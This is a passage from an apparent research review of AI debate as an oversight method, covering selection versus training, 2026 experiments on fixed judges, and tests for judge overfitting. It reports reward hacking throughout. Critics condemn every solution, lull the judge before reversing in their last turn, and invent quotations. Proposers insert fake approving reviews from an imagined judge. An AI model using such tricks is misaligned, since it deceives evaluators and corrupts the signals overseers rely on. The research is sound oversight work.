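In a follow-up comment on the study, one of the team distinguished between averaging extra critiques, which gives a steadier estimate of how well an answer stands up to criticism, and searching them for the most damaging one. Averaging had a large effect, while searching had very little, except in the programming debates with rebuttals.

In the main results, the "unoptimized" critic's contribution was the average over a pool of critiques, which made it much steadier than a single critique. In the invented example, if each answer gets one random critique, the right answer comes out ahead about 61% of the time, counting ties as half. If each answer gets the average of its three critiques, the right one always wins. Some of the benefit credited to debate may therefore come from asking the judge the same question in many slightly different ways. But averaging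 can only cancel errors that vary between critiques, so more transcripts won't help if the judge believes a false claim in nearly all of them.

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* (2026) reached a similar result in a much simpler setting, modeled on the pixel game from 2018. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only four of an image's 36 squares. A consultant chose a label for the image and which squares to show, and in debate an opponent chose half of them. To vary how hard the players selected for the judge's approval, the researchers used quantilization, which means choosing at random from a top fraction of the options. The fraction can range from all the options, which makes the choice random, to only the best one, which makes the player exploit the judge as fully as it can.

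As the pressure on the consultant increased, its labels became less accurate on all six sets of images, by 3 to 23 percentage points. In debate, accuracy stayed nearly level, but it was never more than about 3 points higher than the accuracy from averaging the judge's opinions over random sets of squares, without debaters. The researchers concluded that the opponent mostly prevented the first player from reaching the rare combinations of squares that fooled the judge. When they retrained the judge on the evidence the players chose, debate lost its clear advantage over consultancy.

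Averaging works unusually well on images because random squares of an image usually point toward its true label. Random sentences from a long story would rarely answer a question about the plot, so on such tasks a debater's choice of evidence probably helps in a way that averaging can't.

### Can selection stand in for training?

All of these debate results come from selecting among finished outputs, while debate is meant as a training method. If selection predicts the results of training well, experimenters can use it to compare many debate formats before committing to a training run, which takes more compute.

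When a reader pointed out that Khan and colleagues had optimized their debaters only through selection, two of the paper's coauthors defended the method. One called selection a "really good approximation" of what happens in reinforcement learning. The other called it a reasonable approximation of moderate amounts of training, but added that real training could apply much more optimization pressure.

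This view has a mathematical basis. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The ideal solution multiplies the probability of a response with reward r by a factor proportional to exp(r/λ), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Best-of-n selection multiplies the probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹, which has the same form if the reward is log u and 1/λ is n − 1. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that the two are essentially equivalent after a transformation of the reward that preserves the ranking of responses. But real training may not reach the ideal solution, and it often uses a weak penalty or none.

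Experiments by Gao and colleagues partly support using selection to predict the effects of training. At equal scores from the small reward model, selection and reinforcement learning produced fairly similar true quality, although reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher. Reinforcement learning also moved the model much further from its starting point to reach those scores, so a KL divergence of 1.84 doesn't represent the same amount of optimization in selection as in training. Because of the similarity in quality, Gould and colleagues expect the slope of accuracy against win rate to carry over to training better than the accuracy figures themselves. They also argue that their selection was strong enough to be informative, because it raised win rates by more than 20 points and produced overoptimization in some cases.

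However, the same formula shows that selection can do little to amplify behavior that is very rare in the starting model. The factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ is never larger than n, so a trick that appears in one answer out of a million can appear in at most 16 out of a million after best-of-16 selection, however highly the judge scores it. Raising a trick from one answer in 10,000 to 90% of selected answers would require an n of about 23,000. Training has no such limit, and in Kenton and colleagues' training runs without a critic, one way of manipulating the judge spread to nearly every answer.

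Selection also handles each question separately. If one phrase fools the judge on every programming problem, best-of-n has to find it again each time, while a model in training can learn it on one problem and use it on the rest. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect such universal exploits, which may be the most important ones for training.

A subtler difference is that training can raise the score without raising the quality that usually goes with it. Suppose the judge's score and true quality have a correlation of 0.5 across a model's ordinary answers. The best-scoring answer out of 1,000 will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average in score, and on average about 1.6 above in quality. Selection improves quality because it chooses among answers in which score and quality are already correlated. Training could reach the same score by changing only the tone,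 with no gain in quality. The similar curves for the two methods suggest that this didn't happen much in 2022. But Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

Gould and colleagues treat success under selection as necessary but not sufficient for a debate format to work in training. It may not even be necessary, because a format could fail under selection and then succeed once the critic has learned to find errors that it missed at the start. The evidence on fixed critics conflicts. Under selection, a fixed critic brought nearly all of the benefit. In preliminary training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a frozen critic did no better than having no critic, and they concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. The tasks and models differed, but a fixed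 critic is also likely to help less in training. A proposer that selects from fifty finished answers has few chances to find one whose errors the critic overlooks, whereas a proposer in training can learn over thousands of debates which errors the critic misses.

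## What do debaters learn under reinforcement learning against a fixed judge?

Two studies from 2026 trained a proposer and a critic together, using the judge's verdicts to update the model's weights. Both used competition mathematics, where every problem has a known answer. The researchers used those answers only to measure the results, keeping them from the judge and out of the debate rewards. In both studies the proposer learned to solve more problems. In the first, by Wells and colleagues, the judge became much worse at recognizing correct solutions. In the second, by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the judge avoided this decline, but only after the team limited how much the critic could write.

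### A critic that attacks everything

Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. They took their problems from the harder levels of MATH, a standard collection of competition questions. In the short version of the debate, the proposer writes a solution and the critic responds. In the long version, the proposer then replies and the critic gets a final turn. For comparison, they also trained one proposer with no critic, which they expected to do worst, and one on the answer key, which they expected to do best.

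Accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate finished between the two comparison runs, as expected. With a copy of Qwen3-30B as judge, the runs were hard to tell apart. That judge could classify almost every solution correctly at the start, so a critic had little to add.

In the long debates, the Llama judge's accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The transcripts showed that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it contained an error, repeating that the solution was incomplete or fell short of a proof. The critic had also learned to agree at first that the solution looked correct, then declare it wrong in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same tactics misled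 the stronger judge, though more slowly and less completely.

Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the game more than the models. The critic was rewarded when the judge rejected a solution, gained nothing from honesty, and always spoke last. They suggest penalizing the critic when the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious, or having both sides submit their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these changes would produce a sound game or only reveal another way to exploit it.

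The gain in accuracy is also preliminary. It comes from one random seed, and the researchers spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for the proposer without a critic. They also limited every text, including the private reasoning, to 768 tokens (several hundred words), so some of the improvement in all the runs may have come from learning to finish a solution within that limit.

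### How answers improve while verdicts get worse

As in best-of-n selection, a judge that rejects correct solutions can still be useful if it ranks the attempts at a problem in the right order. For each problem, Wells and colleagues ran eight debates and subtracted the average proposer reward from each proposer's reward. Training then makes a solution more likely if its reward was above average, even if all eight rewards were low.

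This example uses invented scores for three solutions to one problem, two right and one wrong. Each score is the chance that the judge accepts the solution.

| | Right, clearly written | Right, less clear | Wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with a fair critic | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Difference from average | +0.15 | +0.05 | −0.20 | |
| Score with a harsh critic | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
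| Difference from average | +0.15 | +0.05 | −0.20 | |
| Score when the critic nearly always wins | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Difference from average | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 | |

With the fair critic, the judge leans the right way on all three solutions. The harsh critic lowers every score by 0.30, so the judge leans toward rejecting all three and is right about only one. But each score's difference from the average stays the same, so the proposer learns exactly what it learns with the fair critic.

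This stops working when the critic wins almost every debate. If the judge accepts 1% of solutions, the chance that it rejects all eight attempts at a problem is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. All eight rewards are then equal, so the proposer learns nothing from that problem. The few solutions that win may do so by luck.

The example also assumes that the harsh critic hurts right and wrong solutions equally. If its attacks worked better against correct solutions, perhaps because they contained more steps to complain about, the order could reverse and training would make the answers worse. The rising accuracy suggests that this didn't happen during Wells and colleagues' runs, but a developer without an answer key couldn't check this directly.

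### Training both roles at Google DeepMind

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a fixed judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for high school students. The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it, so for most of the training the judge was weaker than the model it was grading.

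In the main experiment, the proposer writes a solution, the critic writes one critique, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct. Both debaters can reason privately before writing. They divide a reward of one according to the judge's eight verdicts, so each can gain only at the other's expense. A debater that formats its reasoning incorrectly gets −1 instead, and a critic that exceeds its word limit loses reward in proportion to the excess.

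One model plays both roles, and the researchers had to work out which of its texts deserved the credit for a verdict. For each problem, they do the following:

1. Choose one turn of the debate at random.
2. Write every earlier turn once, so that the debate up to that point is fixed.
3. Write several different versions of the chosen turn.
4. Finish each version of the debate and collect the judge's verdicts.
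5. Adjust the model using only the different versions of the chosen turn.

If the procedure picks the critique to train on, it compares several critiques of the same solution, so an especially weak solution can't make one critique look better than another. If it picks the solution, it compares several solutions, but each gets only one new critique, so an unusually effective critique can make a good solution score poorly. In a two-turn debate, about half of each batch trains the proposer and half trains the critic.

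The comparison run has the same proposer and judge but no critic. A third run rewards the proposer for matching the answer key and serves as an approximate ceiling.

### A measure that catches errors in both directions

To track the judge, the team used the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which measures how closely the verdicts follow the truth. It is 1 if every verdict is correct, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. The formula is

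MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and TN is the number it rejects.

Suppose a judge reads 100 solutions, 60 of them correct, at three different times. The proposer has learned to exploit the judge in the second column, and the critic has learned to do so in the third.

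| | At the start | Proposer exploits the judge | Critic exploits the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted (TP) | 54 | 58 | 20 |
| Correct, rejected (FN) | 6 | 2 | 40 |
| Wrong, accepted (FP) | 10 | 28 | 2 |
| Wrong, rejected (TN) | 30 | 12 | 38 |
| Share accepted | 64% | 86% | 22% |
| MCC | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

In the first column, the numerator is 54 × 30 − 10 × 6, or 1,560, and the denominator is about 2,352, which gives a coefficient of 0.66. In the second column, the judge accepts many more solutions and the proposer's reward rises by a third, although the proposer solves no more problems. The coefficient falls because most of the newly accepted solutions are wrong. It falls about as far in the third column, where the proposer's reward has collapsed. The judge has become much less informative in both cases, which reward alone would not show because it rises in one and falls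 in the other.

Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in this coefficient during training, but the coefficient could also fall for another reason. As a proposer improves, its remaining errors may be subtler, and an unchanged judge would then miss more of them. The proposer also improved in the debate runs, though, and the coefficient stayed steady for much longer there, so subtler errors can't easily explain the difference between the two kinds of training.

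### A higher peak that lasts

Without a critic, the judge's coefficient fell steadily. The proposer's reward kept rising, while its accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. In the debate runs, which included a critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7%, and stayed near that level. Training on the answer key produced a peak of 77.3%. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the answer key (2.11 of 4.67 percentage points, before rounding).

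Maintaining accuracy as training continues is more useful than the extra two points. On tasks without an answer key, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method whose accuracy peaks and then declines will usually leave the developer with a worse model than the best one produced during training.

Debate took longer to reach that point. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable, and only half of each batch taught the model to solve problems. A steady win rate can't show whether two players have stopped learning or are improving at the same speed, so the team matched saved proposers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The critic improved for about the first quarter of training and the proposer for about the first 40%. There was no clear sign that the two were stuck in a cycle of countering each other's latest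 tactic.

The two-point difference is less certain than the paper's estimate implies. The paper puts the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, which corresponds to a gap of about three standard errors. The researchers acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats attempts at the same problem as independent, when they tend to succeed together on easy problems and fail together on hard ones. If the attempts contained only a quarter as much information as independent ones, the gap would be 1.5 standard errors and the probability about 93%.

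The figures also combine only three runs without a critic and four debate runs, which differed in their word limits and prompts. The team picked each run's best point by its accuracy on the held-out problems and then reported accuracy from the same data, which makes every peak look slightly too high. The ceiling comes from a single run, with a 95% interval of very roughly 76% to 79%. Varying the ceiling across that interval while keeping the other two figures fixed moves the recovered share from 45% to anywhere between about a third and two thirds.

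### What the proposer learned without a critic

The proposer's most common trick was to add passages to its solution in which an imagined judge or critic checked the steps and approved them. After 30% of the training, about 90% of solutions contained such passages, and by 60% nearly all of them did. The proposer also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on unproven shortcuts, and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed.

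One published example uses a problem about a secretary who always types the letter on top of the pile. The boss delivers nine letters in order. At lunch, a colleague learns only that the eighth has been typed, and the solver must count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that the ninth letter always comes first after lunch, which gives 2⁷, or 128, orders because each of the first seven letters is either still in the pile or not. But the ninth letter may already be typed, or it may arrive after some of the afternoon's typing is done. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, and summing over all possible piles gives 704.

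After reaching 128, the proposer wrote approving reviews as if from both the critic and the judge, one of which ended "Correct, logical, consumable. Success." The real judge retraced the argument, found the same two choices for each letter, and accepted the answer. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The prompts may have suggested this trick. According to the proposer's instructions, an opponent called Bob would scrutinize its work and it would have to convince a judge. The judge's instructions for these runs also mentioned Bob but explained that he was absent. If the proposer's prompt had mentioned neither Bob nor the judge, it might have found a different weakness. The reward would still have pushed it to look for one, though, and in every single-player setup the team tried, the proposer ended up exploiting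 the judge.

### What the two sides learned in debate

With a critic present, the proposer did not come to rely on these tricks, although it still used shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic settled on two kinds of objection. It pointed to steps that the proposer had actually skipped or failed to justify, which often persuaded the judge. It also complained about the wording of the problem, for example that it didn't say whether the numbers were real or complex. These complaints sometimes won a few of the eight verdicts but seldom a majority.

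In one debate, the problem was to minimize a product of two sums, given that the sums add up to 8. The proposer reduced it to finding the smallest value of one sum for which a certain cubic equation has three positive solutions. It then used a condition that is necessary for three positive solutions but not sufficient. In fewer than 100 words, the critic pointed out that the cubic has only one real solution at the proposer's chosen value, so the proposed minimum can't be reached. The judge confirmed this by working through the algebra and rejected the answer. The proposer's answer was about 15.86, while the true minimum is about 15.97, so a judge checking only whether the result looked plausible would probably have missed the error.

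In another debate, the solution was correct and the critic bluffed, accusing the proposer of contradicting itself in a special case that the proposer had checked properly. The judge went through the accusation line by line and dismissed it. In both examples, the judge checked the critic's objection instead of summarizing it, which Elasky and colleagues found necessary for debate to help on visible problems. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate those outcomes, so the examples can't show how often the judge succeeded.

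The critic's instructions had little lasting effect. One prompt called the critic an "Honest Broker" with a duty to confirm correct solutions. Another told it to give the strongest possible evidence against the solution and never suggest that it was correct. The critic often conceded early in training, but the reward for rejections outweighed the instruction to be honest. By the end it seldom conceded, and it had become the same adversarial nitpicker under both prompts.

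Wells and colleagues had expected something like this. They distinguish a debate's starting conditions, such as the prompts and initial weights, from the rules that shape it throughout, such as who speaks last and what the judge rewards. They suspected that the effect of the starting conditions would fade under long training. If so, prompting a critic to be honest is a weak safeguard, and only the reward or the rules can do much to prevent dishonesty.

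### A weaker judge and one more turn

The judge in the main experiment could reason at length and solve many of the problems itself. Kenton and colleagues also tested a weaker version, turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The weaker judge was exploited sooner. Adding a critic slowed the exploitation, and letting the proposer rebut the critic slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the proposer was nearly as accurate as it had been in ordinary debates with the full-strength judge.

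The rebuttal made no difference with the full-strength judge, whose verdicts already stayed reliable without it. This helps explain why earlier experiments disagreed about extra turns, since their value may depend on how much the judge can work out without them. The weakened judge with the rebuttal started from a lower coefficient than the full-strength judge in two-turn debate, but the two coefficients fell at similar rates. The researchers suggest that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more for final accuracy than how good it is at the start.

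The debaters behaved worse, however. Against the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It made up quotations from the solution or claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, using bold type and capitals. Its valid criticisms were almost all about copying mistakes. The judge readily accepted the critic's claims when there was no rebuttal. When the proposer rebutted the critic, it also used capitals and accusations, but the judge relied more on the mathematics.

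The published example of a useful rebuttal is weak evidence that a rebuttal's content matters. The proposer had solved a problem correctly and checked the answer. The critic vaguely urged the judge to look closely at a derivative that the solution didn't need. The proposer's rebuttal mostly repeated that the derivative was standard and called the criticism baseless. The judge sided with the proposer, but it might well have done so without the rebuttal.

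### Models told to get it wrong

The team also told the proposer to give a convincing solution with a wrong answer. At first it obeyed, though not always skillfully. On one problem it went through five cases, found that none worked, and still gave 1,024 as the answer. Sometimes it revealed the deception by saying that it was supposed to be wrong.

Training removed this behavior. The proposer learned to ignore the instruction and solved problems about as accurately as one with the normal prompt, both with and without a critic. Deceiving the judge about a wrong answer was apparently harder than finding the right one. As in the main experiment, the judge's verdicts remained more reliable with a critic.

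With the weakened judge, the proposer without a critic began exploiting the judge later than it did under normal instructions. The researchers think it spent the first fifth of training learning to disregard the prompt, by which time its rewards were so high that it had less to gain from tricks.

A critic prompted to defend wrong solutions and attack right ones behaved differently. With the weakened judge, it invented arithmetic errors until the end of training, and the judge kept accepting them. The proposer's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic. This seems to match Wells and colleagues' result, in which a dishonest critic made the verdicts worse but didn't stop the proposer from learning.

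Both outcomes follow from what the reward happened to favor. The proposer was told not to solve the problem, but training overrode that instruction because solving it was a good way to win. The critic kept following its instruction to fabricate because fabrication was a good way to win against a weak judge. The experiment therefore shows that rewards can overcome a prompt. The researchers call it a relatively mild stress test because overcoming a prompt is much easier than removing a misaligned goal that a model acquired in earlier training.

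### Tricks carry over to new problems

Repeating the training with a fifth of the problems sped everything up, including the exploitation of the judge. Training on the answer key quickly raised the reward on the training problems but raised it much less on new ones. This gap was much smaller with training on the judge's verdicts.

A smaller gap is normally a good sign because it means that a model has learned something general. Kenton and colleagues find it less reassuring here because a judge's weaknesses are probably similar from one problem to the next, while each piece of mathematics is useful on only some problems. Tricks that work everywhere are therefore easier to learn than mathematics that does. A few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could then affect how the model behaves on all the others.

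The explanation is plausible, but the team hasn't confirmed it and says it doesn't fully understand the gap. Memorization could also contribute. When an answer key determines the reward, a model that sees the same few problems many times can earn full reward by remembering the answers, which wouldn't help on new problems.

### Alternatives that failed

Two simpler remedies did worse than having no critic. In one, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it rated better, which was meant to make wrong solutions less convincing next to right ones. The proposer learned to exploit the judge faster this way, because a model learns the judge's preferences more efficiently from direct comparisons, and those preferences included things other than correctness.

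In the other, the proposer had to write its solution as short numbered steps that the judge could check one by one. Accuracy reached a lower peak and later fell faster. The researchers speculate that satisfying the format took effort away from the mathematics.

Some changes to debate itself also failed. In preliminary runs, allowing draws and using a fixed critic each gave results similar to or worse than having no critic, although a fixed critic had been enough in the selection experiments at Arcadia Alignment.

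The conflict may also arise because the untrained critic often conceded early in the main DeepMind runs, and a fixed critic would presumably have kept conceding. The selection experiments also averaged over a pool of critiques for each answer, while a proposer in training receives one critique at a time. Wells and colleagues say they would most like to add a fixed critic as a control.

### A critic that knows the answer

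The critic's reward leveled off early in the main experiment, which could mean that it couldn't find more errors or that it couldn't convince the judge of them. To separate these explanations, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained only the critic, using the true answers. They rewarded one version for classifying solutions correctly and the other when the judge reached the correct verdict, so the second had to defend right solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

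The first version learned to classify solutions reasonably well, including new ones, while the second improved only slowly. The two rewards aren't on the same scale, so the learning curves don't show exactly how much harder persuasion was. But the model could clearly recognize errors, and much of that ability did not affect the verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too unlikely to change its initial judgment.

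This complicates Elasky and colleagues' finding that debate helps only if the critic is a better classifier than the judge. A critic can apparently become a better classifier in training and still struggle to pass that ability on. An ordinary critic, rewarded for every rejection, has an easier task than this one. It never has to convince the judge that a good solution is good, and it can earn its reward through any weakness that makes the judge reject a solution.

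The judge's task may have made persuasion unnecessarily hard. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Because a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer, the judge may have to solve the whole problem to know whether a real error found by the critic matters. The 2018 argument for debate relied on the judge having to check only one small claim.

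### What word limits prevent and what they cost

The DeepMind results depend on a limit on the critic's visible text, which the team added after earlier runs had failed. Without it, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques, exploited the judge's preference for length, and soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report in a post about the work that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed.

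This partly matches what the example of the three scores suggests would happen once rejection is almost certain. But a vanishing signal should make accuracy stall instead of collapse, so something else must have pulled it down. The few remaining differences in reward may have favored solutions for reasons other than correctness. The critic's training may also have interfered with the proposer's, since both use the same weights.

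Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all stabilized training and gave similar accuracy. At 150 words the critic was already more aggressive, used more bold type and emphatic language, and could sometimes dominate the debate. Kenton and colleagues conclude from this that "hacking the judge is probably the default result from training with debate" unless the designers restrict the players. In their post, they also suspect that strong optimization will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it.

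A word limit is a crude form of prevention. The critic can still reason privately at any length, but it has to fit the result into a paragraph. A paragraph is long enough to point out that a cubic has only one real solution, but it may be too short to explain a subtle error in a long proof, especially to a judge that needs the intermediate steps spelled out. Proposers could then learn to make errors that take more than 150 words to explain. The mathematics problems in this study were short, so they don't show how serious this would be for a research report or a large piece of software.

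The critic also has an advantage that the limit doesn't remove. It reads the solution before it writes and can adapt its attack, while the proposer has to prepare for every attack in advance. Kenton and colleagues regard this partly as a strength, because only the model's answers matter after training, and those should have survived the harshest opposition available. They accept that the critic may lie, and compare it to a defense attorney who argues a case regardless of the client's guilt, although a prosecutor would be a closer comparison.

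They also admit that their critics fell short of the comparison. The transcripts mixed real objections with demands that the judge reject the solution for flaws the critics called catastrophic and irrefutable. Wells and colleagues similarly defend dishonest critics by suggesting that only the quality of the proposal may matter in the end, but they think the exploitation of the judge may be their most important finding.

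The critic's bluffing is also a concern because, in the DeepMind runs, the same model learned both to bluff and to solve problems. The team uses debate mainly to keep mistakes in the rewards from teaching a model that cheating works, a lesson it might carry into other work. A critic that wins by inventing quotations learns much the same lesson. Neither study measured whether practice as a dishonest critic affected the model's honesty elsewhere. Separate weights for the two roles would reduce the risk but double the memory needed.

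### Why the two studies differ

The main differences between the experiments are these:

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Qwen3-30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Room to improve on the problems | Little, before the limit on reasoning | Considerable |
| Limit on each critique | 768 tokens | 50 to 150 words |
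| Last speaker | Critic | Critic, except in runs with a rebuttal |
| Accuracy without a critic | Rose | Rose, then fell |
| Judge's verdicts in debate | Got worse | Stayed roughly stable |

Speaking last can't explain the difference by itself, because the critic also spoke last in DeepMind's main experiment. But in the long debates, Wells and colleagues' critic had two turns and used the first to lull the judge. The word limit is a more likely explanation, because DeepMind's critics also overwhelmed the judge before the team introduced a limit.

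Kenton and colleagues emphasize the difficulty of the problems. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH problems before training, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning. Easy problems also give a critic few real errors to find. If 90% of solutions are correct, a critic that convinces the judge of every real error and no false ones wins 10% of its debates, and it can win more only by persuading the judge to reject correct solutions. If 70% are correct, honest criticism can win 30%. Bluffing can still increase the critic's win rate in the second case, but the critic has three times as many chances to win by finding a real error.

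The results for the proposer without a critic are harder to explain. It kept improving in Wells and colleagues' study but deteriorated in DeepMind's, although Llama 3.1 8B, the judge in the first study, should be easier to fool. The length of training may explain the difference. The DeepMind team updated all of the model's weights and continued training well past the point where accuracy peaked. A longer run might have produced the same decline in Qwen3-30B, Wells and colleagues' proposer. It might also have shown whether that proposer could keep learning from a judge that had almost stopped accepting its answers.

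## How can better arguments be told apart from exploitation of one judge?

Researchers can show finished debates to an unseen judge, a model whose preferences were not used to select or train the debaters. A debater that has learned one judge's quirks should lose most of its advantage when the judge changes, while one that has learned to find better evidence should keep it. But a debater that exploits an error both judges make will keep its advantage too, so researchers also need to check the judges' decisions against known correct answers.

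### What each explanation predicts

The table lists three explanations for a rising win rate and what should happen during optimization under each one. Win rates are against a fixed opponent, such as an earlier version of the debater. The last row applies only when a proposer chooses its own answers.

| | Debater argues better | Debater exploits one judge | Debater exploits an error all model judges share |
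|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate before the training judge | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Win rate before an unseen judge | Rises | Hardly changes | Rises |
| Judge accuracy | Rises with both judges | Flat or falling with the training judge, little change with the unseen one | Flat or falling with both judges |
| Answer accuracy | Rises | Flat or falling | Flat or falling |

Arnesen and colleagues checked their win rates with GPT-4o, but they couldn't rule out an error that GPT-4o shares with their training judge. Only judge accuracy and answer accuracy can distinguish better arguments from a shared error, and nobody can measure either on the questions debate is meant for.

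Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, shows how measuring accuracy can expose a misleading win rate. Wang trained small models to solve grade-school mathematics problems, with a judge's approval as the only reward and no opponent. When a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters judged a model half its size, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 69% to 90%, while the smaller model's accuracy went from 61% to 59%. Training the smaller model on the answer key instead raised its accuracy by about five points, so it was capable of improving but didn't improve when trained on the judge's approval.

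Exploitation and improvement can occur in the same experiment. In the one by Wells and colleagues, the critic exploited the judge while the proposer's answers improved. Averages can also hide exploitation that affects only one kind of question. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or decline. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the model trained with that judge then refused to answer 98% of new questions about them. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the problem.

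Another test is to edit finished debates. If bold type is helping a debater win, removing it should eliminate the advantage, even though the evidence is unchanged. Khan and colleagues did something similar when they relabeled verified quotations to see whether the labels affected their judge's verdicts. This gives direct evidence of what influences a verdict, but only for features that someone thinks to edit.

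### Forty debates with new judges

In Khan and colleagues' tournament, GPT-4-Turbo both selected the arguments and judged the matches. Afterwards, the team gave the transcripts of all 40 matches to Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo to judge. The ranking changed little, with the same three debaters in the top three places and the same four in last place under every judge. Judge accuracy still rose with debater skill.

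The winners' leads shrank under the other two judges, however. GPT-3.5-Turbo using the best of sixteen arguments beat its single-argument version 77% of the time when GPT-4-Turbo judged, 73% when Claude 2.1 judged and 64% when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. Across all 40 matches, the win rate differed from 50% by an average of 9.4 points with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, 7.5 with Claude 2.1 and 5.1 with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

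This could mean that the debaters had overfitted to GPT-4-Turbo, but switching to a weaker judge would produce the same result. Suppose a new judge guesses at random in 40% of debates and otherwise agrees with the old one. A win rate of 77% then falls to 66%, and a judge accuracy of 80% falls to 68%. The slope relating judge accuracy to debater skill also shrinks by 40%, even if no argument was tailored to the old judge. The team did find that stronger judges produced larger gaps between debaters and were more accurate at every level of debater skill.

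The published win rates offer a rough way to tell overfitting from weaker judging. Overfitting should mainly shrink leads from selecting arguments, because GPT-4-Turbo made the selections. Weaker judging should shrink all leads by about the same proportion, including those from using a better model. The table gives average leads, in percentage points above 50%.

| | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 2.1 | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
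|---|---|---|---|
| More selective over less selective version of the same model (10 matches) | 6.9 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| Side favored by GPT-4-Turbo in matches between different models (15 matches) | 13.1 | 9.9 | 6.6 |

The leads from selection kept 83% of their size with Claude 2.1 as judge and 58% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The leads between different models kept 76% and 51%. The gains from selection therefore carried over at least as well as the gains from using a better model, which suggests that the leads shrank mainly because these judges were weaker. The comparison is imprecise because each win rate has a standard error of about two points and many of the debaters in the comparison between models also used selection.

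One match is especially hard to explain by overfitting to the judge. GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose arguments GPT-4-Turbo had picked as the best of sixteen, debated Claude 2.1, which used a single unselected argument. GPT-3.5-Turbo won 42% of the time when GPT-4-Turbo judged, 50% when Claude 2.1 judged, and 53% when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. If selection had mostly suited the arguments to GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo should have won less often with the other judges.

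Khan and colleagues do see some sign of a mismatch. Claude 2.1, debating with the best of sixteen arguments, ranked fourth when GPT-4-Turbo judged, but seventh when Claude 2.1 judged and eighth when GPT-3.5-Turbo did. They suggest that the new judges were persuaded by different arguments from those the scoring model had picked. The averages above are compatible with some overfitting, but not much.

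This is reassuring about best-of-n selection with small n, but it is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning. It also can't rule out an error that all three judges share. Judge accuracy rises with debater skill, which is better evidence against a shared error.

### Splitting a ten-point gain

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of an answer's true quality, the judge's bias and random noise. To compare judges, it helps to divide the bias into errors only that judge makes and errors other judges also make. Switching to a judge not used in training exposes only the errors specific to the training judge.

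Suppose a newly trained debater beats its earlier version 60% of the time under the training judge, ten points above an even match, but only 56% of the time under an unseen judge. Some of the four lost points may be due to weaker judging. If leads between debaters that nobody optimized shrink by 20% when the judge changes, the ten-point gain would have shrunk to eight even without overfitting. Weaker judging would then account for two of the lost points and overfitting for the other two.

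The six points that transfer to the unseen judge could come from better evidence or from an error the judges share. The table shows both possibilities. The unseen judge decides every debate in it.

| | Old debater against its copy | New debater with better evidence against old | New debater exploiting a shared error against old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins when defending the right answer | 70% | 80% | 72% |
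| Wins when defending the wrong answer | 30% | 32% | 40% |
| Win rate, both sides averaged | 50% | 56% | 56% |
| Judge accuracy when the debater meets its own copy | 70% | 78% | 62% |

The last row again uses the Elo formula. The win rates are identical in both cases, but judge accuracy rises by eight points in one and falls by eight in the other. A confident tone could produce the fall if both judges mistake confidence for knowledge. The side defending the correct answer often has good quotations already, so confidence adds little to its case, but it may be the best thing the other side has. Even a trick that helped both sides equally would transfer from one judge to the other without making the verdicts more accurate.

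### Why a different model may not be independent

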